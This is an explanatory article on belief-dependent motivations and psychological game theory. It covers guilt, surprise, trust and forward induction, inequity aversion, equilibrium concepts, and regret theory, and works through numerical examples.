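# Belief-dependent motivations in economics: regret, fear, trust, reciprocity and fairness

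## What it means for a payoff to depend on beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Economists use it to analyse bargaining, auctions, wage setting and voting. In its standard form, players care about what happens, meaning who ends up with how much and perhaps who did what. But a person who feels guilty for letting a friend down, or disappointed by a pay rise smaller than she had counted on, is reacting to the gap between what happened and what somebody expected. Economists call such motives belief-dependent, and the branch of game theory that handles them psychological game theory. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), a survey of the field, focuses mostly on emotions such as guilt, regret, anger and fear, on reciprocity (the wish to answer kindness with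 kindness and unkindness with unkindness), and on people's concern for what others think of them.

### Rules, money and utility

A game form is the set of rules of an interaction, which specify who takes part, what each person can choose and when, what they know when choosing, and what money or goods each person gets from every combination of choices. The rules don't specify what the players want. In *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) remark that this is roughly what "game" means in ordinary speech, whereas game theorists use the word for the rules together with what the players want.

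A player's material payoff, written π, is the money or goods she ends up with. Her utility is the number that a theorist models her as maximising. The two are the same only if she cares about nothing but her own money and does not mind risk.

When a player is unsure what will happen, the usual assumption is that she maximises expected utility. The ingredients, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lays them out, include a utility function, which attaches a number to each consequence, and a probability function. Together they give a value for each action a:

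EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here s runs over the states of the world, p(s) is the probability she gives to state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of action a in that state. She picks the action with the largest EU. Suppose she can have $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. If her utility equals the amount of money, the toss has an EU of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and the certain $40 has an EU of 40, so she tosses. If her utility is the square root of the money, the toss has an EU of 5 and the certain $40 about 6.3, so she takes the $40.

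Beliefs enter this formula as the probabilities p, which a player uses to predict what her action will bring. In the standard theory, the utility u of an outcome is the same whatever anybody expected beforehand. Psychological game theory allows u to depend on beliefs too.

### The taxi passenger

Battigalli and Dufwenberg introduce the idea with a passenger who takes a taxi from the airport in a foreign country. She has M dollars in her wallet and chooses a tip t, a whole number from 0 to M. The driver gets t and she keeps M − t. The driver makes no decisions, and the two will not meet again. A passenger who cared only about her own money would tip nothing.

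This passenger, however, feels guilty when she lets people down. Her utility is

u = (M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

where τ (tau) is the tip the driver expects. The expression max(τ − t, 0) is the amount by which she falls short of it, and it is zero if she matches or exceeds it. The sensitivity parameter θ (theta) measures how many dollars of her own she would give up to spare the driver one dollar of shortfall. The table shows her utility for several tips when she has $20.

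| Tip | θ = 2, driver expects $5 | θ = 0.5, driver expects $5 | θ = 2, driver expects $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | **17.5** | 4 |
| $3 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| $5 | **15** | 15 | 9 |
| $6 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| $8 | 12 | 12 | **12** |
| $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best tip is in bold. While her tip is below τ, each extra dollar costs her 1 and removes θ of guilt. If θ is greater than 1, the guilt removed outweighs the cost, so she keeps adding dollars until she reaches τ, where there is no guilt left to remove. If θ is less than 1, the cost outweighs the guilt removed, so she gives nothing. If θ is exactly 1, every tip from zero to τ suits her equally well.

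The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that guilt is proportional to the shortfall. If guilt grew with the square of the shortfall, a passenger with θ = 0.5 facing a driver who expected $5 would tip $4, because tipping the fifth dollar would reduce guilt by less than a dollar's worth.

The passenger with θ = 2 might meet a driver who expects $5 or one who expects $8. A given tip leaves her and the driver with the same money in either taxi. With the first driver, she prefers tipping $5 to tipping $8 (a utility of 15 against 12). With the second, she prefers tipping $8 to tipping $5 (12 against 9). A standard game assigns one utility to "she keeps $15, the driver gets $5" and one to "she keeps $12, the driver gets $8". Her utility depends on beliefs in the sense that no pair of fixed numbers can rank the two outcomes both ways.

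The formula implies that a passenger with θ = 2 would give the driver all $20 if he expected it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg concede that this is probably unrealistic, and that she might find such a driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. They treated reasonable and unreasonable expectations alike to keep the model simple.

### Acting on a guess

The passenger cannot observe τ, the tip the driver expects on average. A first-order belief is a belief about how people, including the believer, will act. If the driver thinks tips of $4 and $6 are equally likely, that is a first-order belief, and its average is τ = 5. A second-order belief is a belief about another person's first-order belief, such as the passenger's guess at τ. Her utility therefore depends on something she does not know. Battigalli and colleagues liken this to the value of an umbrella, which depends on tomorrow's weather.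 Economists have long used utilities that vary with an unknown state of the world. The passenger averages over the possible values of τ, as the expected-utility rule requires.

Suppose the passenger thinks the driver is equally likely to expect $2 or $8. She gains from adding another dollar if θ times the probability that the driver expects more than she is already giving is greater than 1. Up to $2 that probability is 1, so she keeps adding if θ is above 1. Between $2 and $8 it is one half, so she keeps adding only if θ is above 2. A passenger with θ = 1.5 therefore tips $2 and one with θ = 3 tips $8, and neither tips the average expectation of $5.

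An earlier version of the story, in *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009), puts the passenger's guess itself in the utility function. She loses 2 · max(μ − t, 0), where μ is her expectation of the driver's expectation, and she tips μ, which would be $5 in the case above. The two formulas can differ only when she is uncertain what the driver expects. Using τ in the formula has the advantage of separating what she cares about, the driver's shortfall, from how she handles not knowing it.

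Her guess matters even more when there are only two options. In a small game form that Battigalli and colleagues use, Bob can take $4 for himself or share it equally with Ann, who has no move. Ann's expected payoff in dollars is twice the probability she gives to his sharing. Let q be Bob's guess of that probability. If he takes the money, Ann gets nothing, which he estimates is 2q less than she expected, so his expected utility is 4 − 2θq. If he shares, it is 2. Sharing is best when θq is at least 1. With θ = 1.5, Bob shares if he thinks Ann's probability is 0.8 and takes everything if he thinks it is 0.5. A θ above 1 was enough to make the passenger tip when she knew τ, but it is not enough here, because the less Ann expects Bob to share, the less he disappoints her by taking everything.

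### Caring about others without caring about beliefs

Standard game theory can include motives beyond one's own money. The simplest is altruism, where a player's utility is their own payoff plus a fraction of what the others get. James Andreoni's 1990 theory of warm glow adds a benefit to the giver from the act of giving, apart from the good the gift does.

Inequity aversion is the best-known alternative, in the form proposed by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players i and j with money payoffs x_i and x_j, the utility of player i is

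U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The weight α measures dislike of being behind, and β dislike of being ahead. With more than two players, each inequality term is an average over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. Someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. Someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away to narrow her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a player who is behind will pay $1 to cost the other player $1.25.

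The formula accounts for a famous result in the ultimatum game, that some responders refuse low offers. One person proposes how to divide, say, $100, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept an offer of $20. Under the formula, a responder's payoff is 20 − 60α if she accepts and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses if α is greater than one third.

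Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, class all these as outcome-based preferences, since they depend only on who the players are and how much money each choice brings them. Bob's $4 shows how they differ from guilt:

| What Bob cares about | Utility if he takes | Utility if he shares | He shares when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | 4 | 2 | never |
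| Altruism, with weight a on Ann's money | 4 | 2 + 2a | a ≥ 1 |
| Warm glow worth g from giving $2 | 4 | 2 + g | g ≥ 2 |
| Inequity aversion | 4 − 4β | 2 | β ≥ 0.5 |
| Guilt | 4 − 2θq | 2 | θq ≥ 1 |

Only guilt makes Ann's expectation relevant. If an experimenter told Bob that Ann had high hopes, this could change his choice if he were guilt-averse, but would not change it if he were motivated by altruism, warm glow or inequity aversion.

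Altruists need beliefs once somebody else has a move, but only to predict that move. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) works this out for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An altruist who puts weight a = 0.5 on the other's payoff then cooperates only if she thinks the other will cooperate with a probability below two thirds. Her choice depends on her belief, but her utility from mutual cooperation is 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 whatever she believes.

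According to Capraro and colleagues, outcome-based models can explain why people give money to strangers in the laboratory, turn down low ultimatum offers and cooperate in one-off dilemmas. These models have difficulty explaining experiments like one by John List in 2007. Subjects with $10 could give up to $5 to a person who had $5. About 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50. When List also allowed subjects to take $1 from the other person, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Every division open to the first group was open to the second, so a fixed ranking of divisions cannot explain the change. The result is evidence against models in which utility depends only on outcomes, but it does not establish what should replace them. Perhaps recipients expect less when taking is possible, so subjects feel less guilt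 about giving nothing. Capraro and colleagues favour another explanation, that people want to do what they see as the right thing.

Fehr and Schmidt accepted that people respond to intentions and that economists ought to model this. They left intentions out of their own model because including them requires psychological game theory, which they considered much harder to apply than standard game theory, and they wanted a model that would work for markets and large groups.

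### Where the idea came from

Economists first studied these questions in people choosing alone. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) explored the possibility that money does not fully describe an outcome, since a person who learns that another option would have turned out better may feel regret and may pay to avoid it. Loomes and Sugden proposed their own regret theory the same year. Papers on disappointment by Bell in 1985 and by Loomes and Sugden in 1986 then made utility depend on what a person had expected to get. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti extended the idea to what they named psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend on the beliefs she holds before play begins. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used their framework to model people who want to help those who mean them well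 and hurt those who mean them ill, and showed that payoffs that depend only on actions cannot capture this motive. In 2009 Battigalli and Dufwenberg generalised the theory so that utility could also depend on beliefs that change during play, on other players' beliefs and on players' plans.

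## How psychological games differ from standard games

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti opened their 1989 paper with a game in which only one person moves. A woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes either gift, but she enjoys surprising him, so she wants to send whichever he thinks is less likely.

### Flowers or chocolates

The passage, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg reprint in their survey, contains no formula, but we can write one. Let p be the probability the man assigns to receiving flowers. Suppose the woman's utility is 1 − p if she sends flowers and p if she sends chocolates. She then gets 0 from sending a gift he was sure he would receive and 1 from sending a gift he had ruled out.

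A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. It is pure if each player picks one action for certain. Suppose the woman is certain to send flowers and the man knows it. Then p is 1, so flowers give her 0 and chocolates would give her 1, and she would switch. Sending chocolates for certain fails for the same reason, so there is no pure equilibrium. In equilibrium she must therefore be willing to send either gift, which requires 1 − p = p, or p = ½. She sends each gift half the time, he expects this, and her utility is ½ whichever she sends.

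In a standard game, the theorist has to assign a fixed payoff to each gift. If one gift has the higher payoff, sending it is an equilibrium, and if the payoffs are equal, sending either is. Every standard game with one active player and a finite list of options has a pure equilibrium, because at least one option has the highest payoff. The surprise game has no pure equilibrium, so no choice of fixed payoffs can reproduce it. The woman is indifferent at p = ½ only because the man cannot tell which gift is coming. She would no longer be indifferent if she settled on one and he knew it.

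In a psychological game, unlike a standard game, players' utility can depend on how a mixed strategy is interpreted. Suppose a woman gives a man a gift with probability one half. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti let players randomise, so she might toss a coin, though few people decide on gifts that way. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 theory, she has already made up her mind, and the one half describes the man's uncertainty about her choice. The man may feel differently about a woman who he knows will toss a coin than about one who has decided but whom he cannot predict.

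### Psychological Nash equilibrium

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, restate the 1989 definition for computer scientists. Take a list of strategies σ, one for each player, and a list of beliefs b. The pair (b, σ) is a psychological Nash equilibrium if

b = β(σ), and

u_i(b_i, σ) ≥ u_i(b_i, σ′_i, σ_−i) for every player i and every other strategy σ′_i that i could use.

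Here β(σ) denotes the beliefs under which each player is certain that the others follow σ, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. The inequality is the ordinary Nash condition, with the beliefs b_i the same on both sides. When the woman considers switching from flowers to chocolates, the man's expectations do not change, because he cannot see her change her mind. In the 1989 theory, the only beliefs that affect her utility are her own, so it depends on her guess at p, which is correct in equilibrium.

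A game with only one active player can also have several separate equilibria. In the Bravery Game, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg adapt from the 1989 paper, Bob can act boldly or timidly. Acting boldly is dangerous, but he thinks it worthwhile if Ann expects it of him. If Ann believes he will act boldly with probability α, his utility is 2 − α if he acts boldly and 3(1 − α) if he acts timidly.

| Ann's probability of boldness | Bob's utility if bold | Bob's utility if timid |
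|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is an equilibrium. Bob prefers to be bold if Ann is sure he will be bold, and timid if she is sure he will be timid. If she thinks the two are equally likely, he is indifferent. In a standard game, if Bob were indifferent, every mixture of the two actions would be an equilibrium, so the half-and-half mixture could not be the only equilibrium between the two pure ones.

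Some psychological games have no equilibrium. Finite standard games always have one if players can randomize, and finite psychological games do too if utility also varies continuously with beliefs. In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013) consider players who sort beliefs into a few coarse categories. Bob wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. He gets 1 if he proposes when she isn't expecting it, or holds back when she is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Alice counts as expecting a proposal only if she is certain of it. If Bob is certain to propose, she expects it and he would rather wait. If there is any chance he won't, she doesn't count as expecting it, so he would rather propose for certain. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if Bob can randomize.

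### What the 1989 theory left out

A small trust game shows what the 1989 theory leaves out. Ann can stay out, in which case she and Bob get $1 each, or she can trust Bob with $4, which he can share equally or keep. Bob feels guilty if Ann ends up with less than she expected.

Bob chooses after seeing that Ann trusts him, and her move is evidence of what she expects. His guilt should depend on what he believes at that point, but in the 1989 theory it can depend only on what he believed at the start. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 theory specifies each player's beliefs at every point the game might reach, and utility can depend on any of them. Utility can also depend directly on other people's beliefs, as the taxi passenger's did when it included the driver's expectation τ.

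Other people's plans matter as well. Suppose that, if Bob shares, Ann can keep her $2 or throw it away. If she planned to keep it, she expected something from trusting him, and he lets her down by taking the $4. If she planned to throw it away, she expected nothing, so his taking the money does not disappoint her. The path of play, or sequence of moves, is the same in both cases (Ann trusts, Bob takes). The cases differ only in what she planned to do with the $2, a choice she never got to make.

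The 2009 theory still assumes that people do what they planned and that everybody knows this. In 2019, Battigalli and colleagues treated a player's plan as a belief about their own behaviour, which may turn out to be wrong. A 2009 example shows why the distinction is useful. Cleo pushes Dan over, and he wonders whether to soak her with a bucket of water. If she was trying to hug him, he would rather forgive her, so a theory of his choice has to allow her action to differ from her intention.

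The distinction can change what Bob does in the trust game. Say his sensitivity to guilt is θ = 1.5, and he thinks Ann believes he will share with probability 0.8 if she trusts him. If she trusted him on purpose, she expected 0.8 × $2 = $1.60. Taking the money gives him a utility of 4 − 1.5 × 1.6 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 he gets from sharing, so he shares. If she meant to stay out and trusted him by mistake, she expected only $1. Taking the money then gives him 4 − 1.5 × 1 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so he takes it.

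The table sets the three versions side by side. "Rationalizability" and "self-confirming equilibrium" are ways of predicting play without assuming that beliefs are correct.

| | Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989 | Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009 | Battigalli and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose beliefs enter a player's utility | The player's own | Everyone's | Everyone's |
| Beliefs held when | Before play | At any point | At any point |
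| Orders of belief in utility | All | All | First only |
| Dependence on own plan | No | Only in an extension | Yes |
| Behaviour can depart from plan | No | No | Yes |
| Prediction by | Equilibrium | Equilibrium, rationalizability | Both of these, and self-confirming equilibrium |

In the 2019 version, utility no longer depends on beliefs about beliefs. This makes the version much easier to use and rules out very few of the motives that economists have modelled. It also includes time: a game may run over several periods, each long enough for a person's anger to cool or expectations to reset, and a period may contain several moves in quick succession.

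### Rational planning

In this later formulation, player i's utility is

u_i(z, α_1, …, α_n)

where z is the path of play and α_j is player j's system of first-order beliefs: the probabilities that j gives to the possible paths, at the start and at each later point. A player's α contains a plan, which covers his or her own moves, and a conjecture about everyone else's. If Ann plans to trust with probability t and thinks Bob would share with probability q, the money she expects is (1 − t) × 1 + t × 2q.

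Bob doesn't know Ann's α, so he needs second-order beliefs, written β_i for a general player i, to work out what his actions are worth. At each point h where player i has to move, every available action a has an expected utility ū_i,h(a; β_i). Rational planning is the condition that, at each such point,

if i's plan gives action a a probability above zero, then no other action at h has a higher ū_i,h.

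The plan is part of the belief system β_i. When utility does not depend on the player's own plan, as with guilt, the player can work backwards from the last decision as in a standard game. When it does, as with disappointment, the plan affects the utilities used to judge whether it is the best one. Finding a rational plan is then like finding an equilibrium between the person who plans and the person who later acts. There may be several rational plans, or no definite plan may be rational. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call a player who plans rationally and then carries out the plan subjectively rational.

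Maximising the expected value of u_i doesn't capture every motive. Someone who has just been insulted may want to hit back even though doing so will not make him feel better overall. For these cases, Battigalli and colleagues add a second term, which they call a distortion, to this expected value at the point of decision and assume that the player maximises the sum. They use the distortion to model anger and reciprocity.

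### Equilibrium or rationalizability

Psychological Nash equilibrium requires every belief to be correct. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 paper extends a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, to psychological games. Sequential equilibrium also requires sensible choices at points that play does not reach. In their version, a player never changes his mind about what the others believe, whatever they do.

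Suppose θ is 2.5 in the trust game. If β is Bob's estimate, once Ann has trusted him, of the probability she gave to his sharing, taking is worth 4 − 5β to him and sharing is worth 2. He shares if β is above 0.4. The game has three sequential equilibria:

- Ann is sure that Bob would share, and she trusts him.
- Ann is sure that Bob would take, and she stays out.
- Ann gives 0.4 to his sharing, and she stays out.

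The two equilibria in which Ann stays out require that Bob would keep believing she expected little or nothing from him even if she surprised him by trusting him. But a rational Ann, who could have had $1 for certain, would trust Bob only if she thought he would share with a probability of at least ½. If Bob reasons this way, his β is at least ½, taking is worth at most 1.5 to him, and he shares. If Ann foresees this, she trusts him. Game theorists use the term forward induction for treating an earlier move as evidence about the mover's beliefs.

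Rationalizability generalizes this reasoning. The theorist assumes that the players are rational, that each believes the others are rational as long as their moves are consistent with rationality, that each believes the others believe this, and so on, and keeps the behaviour and beliefs that fit these assumptions. The method does not assume that players' beliefs are correct, although in the trust game with θ = 2.5 they end up correct. Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna (2020), in *Epistemic game theory without types structures*, supply the logical foundations for psychological games.

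With θ = 1.5, the argument does not establish that Bob will share. He shares only if β is at least ⅔, and Ann's trust shows only that it is at least ½. Battigalli and Dufwenberg found that giving Ann more options can make the argument work. Suppose the stakes are tripled, so that she and Bob get $3 each if she stays out, and she can choose among projects worth $8, $10 and $12. Bob can share the proceeds of any project or take them. He shares if θβ is above 1, where β now refers to the project she chose.

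| Project | What Ann could otherwise count on | Ann's half if Bob shares | Lowest probability of sharing that justifies the project | θβ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $3 | $4 | 3/4 | 1.125 |
| $10 | $4 | $5 | 4/5 | 1.2 |
| $12 | $5 | $6 | 5/6 | 1.25 |

If Ann picked the $8 project, Bob would infer that she was at least 75% sure he would share, and he would. She can therefore count on $4 from that project, so she would pick the $10 project only if she were at least 80% sure he would share. By the same reasoning, she chooses the $12 project and Bob shares. The smaller projects affect this result even though she never picks them. With L projects, the result holds whenever θ is above 1 + 1/L.

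Forward induction and sequential equilibrium can also contradict each other. In another of the 2009 examples, Ann and Bob move at the same time. "Up" gives Ann 3 if Bob goes left and 0 if he goes right, "down" gives the reverse, and "middle" gives 2 either way. Bob gets 1 from going right. Going left gives him 4(p − q), where p is the probability he would think Ann had assigned to left if he saw her go up, and q is the same estimate if he saw her go down. In a sequential equilibrium, nothing she does changes his view of her beliefs, so p equals q, he goes right and she goes down. Under forward induction, he infers that she would go up only if she thought left at least ⅔ likely, and down only if she thought it at most ⅓ likely. Then p − q is at least ⅓ and going left gives him at least 4/3, so he goes left and she goes up. In almost all standard games, at least one sequential equilibrium leads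 to an outcome that forward induction also allows.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg think equilibrium is a more doubtful assumption in psychological games than in standard ones. In a sequential equilibrium, if Bob starts out thinking Ann is unkind, he must keep thinking so even after she is unexpectedly generous, and he may respond unkindly. Rationalizability has a drawback too, since the argument for trust requires Ann to know how sensitive Bob is to guilt, which they admit may be unrealistic.

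A third approach suits people who play the same game repeatedly and learn from it. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. For example, Ann might stay out for years because she thinks Bob would take the money, and never find out whether she is right. Battigalli and colleagues recommend this concept for stable patterns in data.

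### Other departures from standard theory

The last mover in a standard game with no hidden moves can ignore beliefs, but Bob has to consider what Ann expected of him. In a psychological game, a player can strictly prefer one action in one equilibrium and the opposite action in another, even though everyone else does the same in both. Rabin showed this with a couple choosing between opera and boxing. Disappointment, for example, can make preferences dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the player will not want to carry out the plan that looks best at the start. Behavior can also depend on what others will learn after their last move, as when someone who might lie cares about being found out.

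### Can a standard game do the same work?

Some economists object that psychological games are just standard games written in an awkward notation. In 1992, Kolpin tried to show something similar by treating players' beliefs as actions they choose. Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider his attempt pioneering, but it covered only the class of psychological games introduced in 1989, and they find his assumptions too convoluted for practical use.

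A simpler approach is to make the person whose beliefs matter a player. The man receiving the gift announces a probability r that it will be flowers, and is fined (1 − r)² if it is flowers and r² if it is chocolates. If he believes the probability is 0.7, his average fine is 0.21 for announcing 0.7, 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and 0.3 for announcing 1. His average fine is always lowest when he announces what he believes, which makes this a proper scoring rule. The woman's utility can now be 1 − r for flowers and r for chocolates, which depends only on actions, and in equilibrium she still chooses each with probability one half.

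The device is sound as long as she trusts him to answer rationally, and it can make a problem easier to solve. It doesn't refute the claim about flowers and chocolates, because the new game has two active players. Battigalli and Dufwenberg object that it also misdescribes the situation. In the original situation, the man makes no announcement and pays no fine, as an experimenter can check, and r is in the woman's utility only because it equals his belief. They add that nobody has shown how to convert every interesting psychological game in this way.

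Economists have used Bayesian games since the 1960s to model players who lack information about each other. Each player has a type, which records what the player knows and believes about the facts. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) shows that these games can already handle some concern for other people's beliefs. For example, a teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question to which he doesn't know the answer. His payoff is 5 for a right answer and −2 for passing. For a wrong answer, it is −5 if his classmate doesn't know the answer either and −15 if she does. A blind guess therefore has an average payoff of 0 if she doesn't know the answer and −5 if she does, so he guesses in the first case and passes in the second.

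A standard Bayesian game can't represent the wish to surprise, because its types describe beliefs about facts, such as whether the answer is yes, while the man's belief about the gift is a belief about what the woman will do. Bjorndahl and colleagues give each type an intended strategy, which others can have beliefs about, alongside the strategy the player actually uses. In equilibrium, the two strategies must agree. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that the psychological Nash equilibria of 1989 correspond to a special class of equilibria in their games. Their approach is more convenient because the types encode the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. It is less impressive as a reduction to standard theory, since they had to add intended strategies, which the Bayesian game lacked.

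Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) argue that standard models with hidden types can imitate some psychological behaviour, including some kinds of reciprocity. But in a standard game, what people learn when they have no move left cannot affect the prediction. Steven Tadelis varied this information in a trust game experiment, and behaviour changed.

### Do beliefs belong in preferences?

In much of economics, a preference only summarizes choices. On this view, called revealed preference, an economist who sees someone tip $5 may describe her as if she had a utility function and beliefs. In a psychological game, her beliefs are a cause of her utility. Economists who model her this way and then ask her what she believes are treating her beliefs as real, not just as part of a description.

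Battigalli and Dufwenberg dismiss this objection. They appeal to introspection, to the fact that people talk about their expectations, and to experiments in which subjects' reported beliefs correlate with their choices. They compare the objection to behaviourism, which psychologists have largely abandoned. They concede that beliefs are hard to measure, a problem that experiments on guilt have had to deal with.

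The comparison with behaviourism will not persuade a committed sceptic, but evidence from choices alone can partly answer the objection. If choices shift when an experimenter changes only what people expect, or who will learn what at the end, a fixed ranking of material outcomes cannot describe them. Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel took an approach that decision theorists may prefer. They started from preferences over material outcomes that vary with how people expect the game to be played, and noted that this reformulates the 1989 theory for games in which everyone moves at once.

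A related worry is that theorists can explain any behavior if they may choose any utility function of outcomes and beliefs. This is true, but it is nearly as true of standard theory, where a suitable utility function will account for any single choice. The general framework makes few predictions until a theorist commits to a particular formula. For example, a taxi passenger who tips $5 when she knows the driver expects $5, and nothing when she knows he expects $8, contradicts the guilt formula unless θ is exactly 1. Evidence for guilt or for anger is therefore not evidence for the framework as a whole.

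### Computing equilibria, and a recent application

Equilibria of psychological games are harder to compute than those of ordinary games. The utility of an outcome may depend on the equilibrium probabilities, so the equations multiply unknowns together. Kwiatkowska and colleagues handle this by solving a non-linear optimisation problem for each set of actions that players might use. They built the method into PRISM-games, a program for checking the behaviour of systems with several interacting agents, and knew of no earlier software that computed psychological equilibria. The method also covers games with a finite number of stages, provided that beliefs concern only the current situation. Their applications include encounters between road users.

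They illustrate the method with a game from the 1989 paper. One player submits a proposal, which goes at random to one of two judges. Her confidence is the probability she gives to acceptance. The first judge gets 6 times her confidence if he accepts and 1 if he rejects, so he accepts when her confidence is above 1/6. The second judge always prefers to reject. The proposer gets 1 plus twice her confidence if the judge accepts, and loses 8 times her confidence if he rejects.

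| Probability that the first judge accepts | Proposer's confidence | Proposer's utility | First judge's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | −8/9 | ½ |
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 3/2 |

All three rows are equilibria. The proposal has its best chance of acceptance in the last row, but that row is also the worst for the proposer, because her hopes are high and half the time the proposal reaches the judge who always rejects.

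Economists have also begun to use psychological games to study topics that have little to do with emotion. *Whataboutism* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) models the habit of answering criticism by pointing to something the critic's own side did. A member of one political camp can insult the other. People drawn at random from both camps then take turns condemning or condoning the insult until somebody condemns it. Condemnation from the previous speaker's own camp always lowers that speaker's utility by 1. If it comes from the rival camp, the speaker can avoid this loss by recalling an equally sensitive occasion on which a member of the rival camp gave offence and no one in that camp objected. The chance of finding such an occasion depends on how people generally behave, so a speaker's utility depends on the whole equilibrium pattern of play as well as on what happened.

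Eliaz and Spiegler compare this with a version that lacks the reply, which is a standard game. Suppose that a member of the rival camp condemns an insult with probability 0.375 and that the satisfaction people get from an insult is spread evenly between 0 and 1.1. Without whataboutism, about 31% of people refrain from the insult. Solving the equations with whataboutism gives about 5%. If the satisfaction ranges up to 1.5, about 19% refrain without whataboutism and nobody does with it. Then nobody's own camp objects, and every critic from the rival camp is answered with whataboutism.

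## Regret

The regret theories of 1982 dealt with individual decisions and led to predictions that expected-utility theory rules out. Regret depends on a person's beliefs when they never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, as is often the case in games.

### Regret theory

Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, and Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, modelled regret by comparing what a person gets with what the option she rejected would have given her in the same state of the world. In disappointment, the comparison is with what she had expected. They assumed that she foresees regret and takes it into account when she chooses.

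Suppose options A and B pay a_s and b_s in state s. Let u be the utility she would get from a payoff that simply came her way, without her having chosen it. If she picks A and state s occurs, her utility is

u(a_s) + R(u(a_s) − u(b_s))

R is an increasing function with R(0) = 0. It lowers her utility when the rejected option would have done better and raises it when the rejected option would have done worse, which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing. She works out the expected value for each option and picks the higher. After some rearranging, this means that she chooses A over B when

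Σ p_s · Q(u(a_s) − u(b_s)) > 0, where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

Q converts one option's lead over the other in a given state into a weight on the decision. It is skew-symmetric (Q(−d) = −Q(d)), so a lead of 5 for B counts against A as much as a lead of 5 for A counts in its favour. The theory also assumes that Q is convex for gains, so a lead of 2 in one state counts for more than leads of 1 in two others, if all three are equally likely. If R were linear, Q would be too, and she would choose as expected-utility theory predicts.

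Convexity can make preferences go round in a circle. Take three equally likely states and three options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let utility equal money and let Q(d) = d|d|, which squares each difference and keeps its sign.

| Comparison | Differences by state | Q of the differences | Probability-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
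| A against B | −1, −1, +2 | −1, −1, +4 | 2/3 |
| B against C | −1, +2, −1 | −1, +4, −1 | 2/3 |
| C against A | +2, −1, −1 | +4, −1, −1 | 2/3 |

She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Yet all three are the same lottery, with equal chances of 1, 2 and 3, so she would be indifferent under expected-utility theory.

The cycle violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Critics of intransitive preferences point out that she might pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to get A back. But by then she would know that all three were available, and her regret could depend on everything she had turned down. John Quiggin's 1994 version of the theory compares each payoff with the best one available in that state. With all three options available, the best payoff is always 3, and each option falls short by 2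 in one state, by 1 in another and by nothing in the third, so she is indifferent among them. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of the theory from axioms much like those Leonard Savage used for expected utility, but without transitivity. In this form, preferences between two options may depend on what else is available.

### The anomalies

Loomes, Sugden and Bell wanted to explain choices that expected-utility theory cannot. One example is the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both probabilities by four should not change the preference of someone who maximises expected utility.

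With Q(d) = d|d| and money in thousands, regret theory predicts both choices. The certain $3,000 beats the gamble by 3 with a probability of 0.2 and falls short by 1 with a probability of 0.8. The sum is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so she takes the $3,000. If separate draws settle the 25% and 20% chances, the $3,000 ticket alone wins with a probability of 0.2, the $4,000 ticket alone with 0.15, and both with 0.05. The sum is then 0.2 × 9 − 0.15 × 16 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.65, so she chooses the $4,000 ticket. She wants to avoid holding a losing ticket when the other would have paid $4,000.

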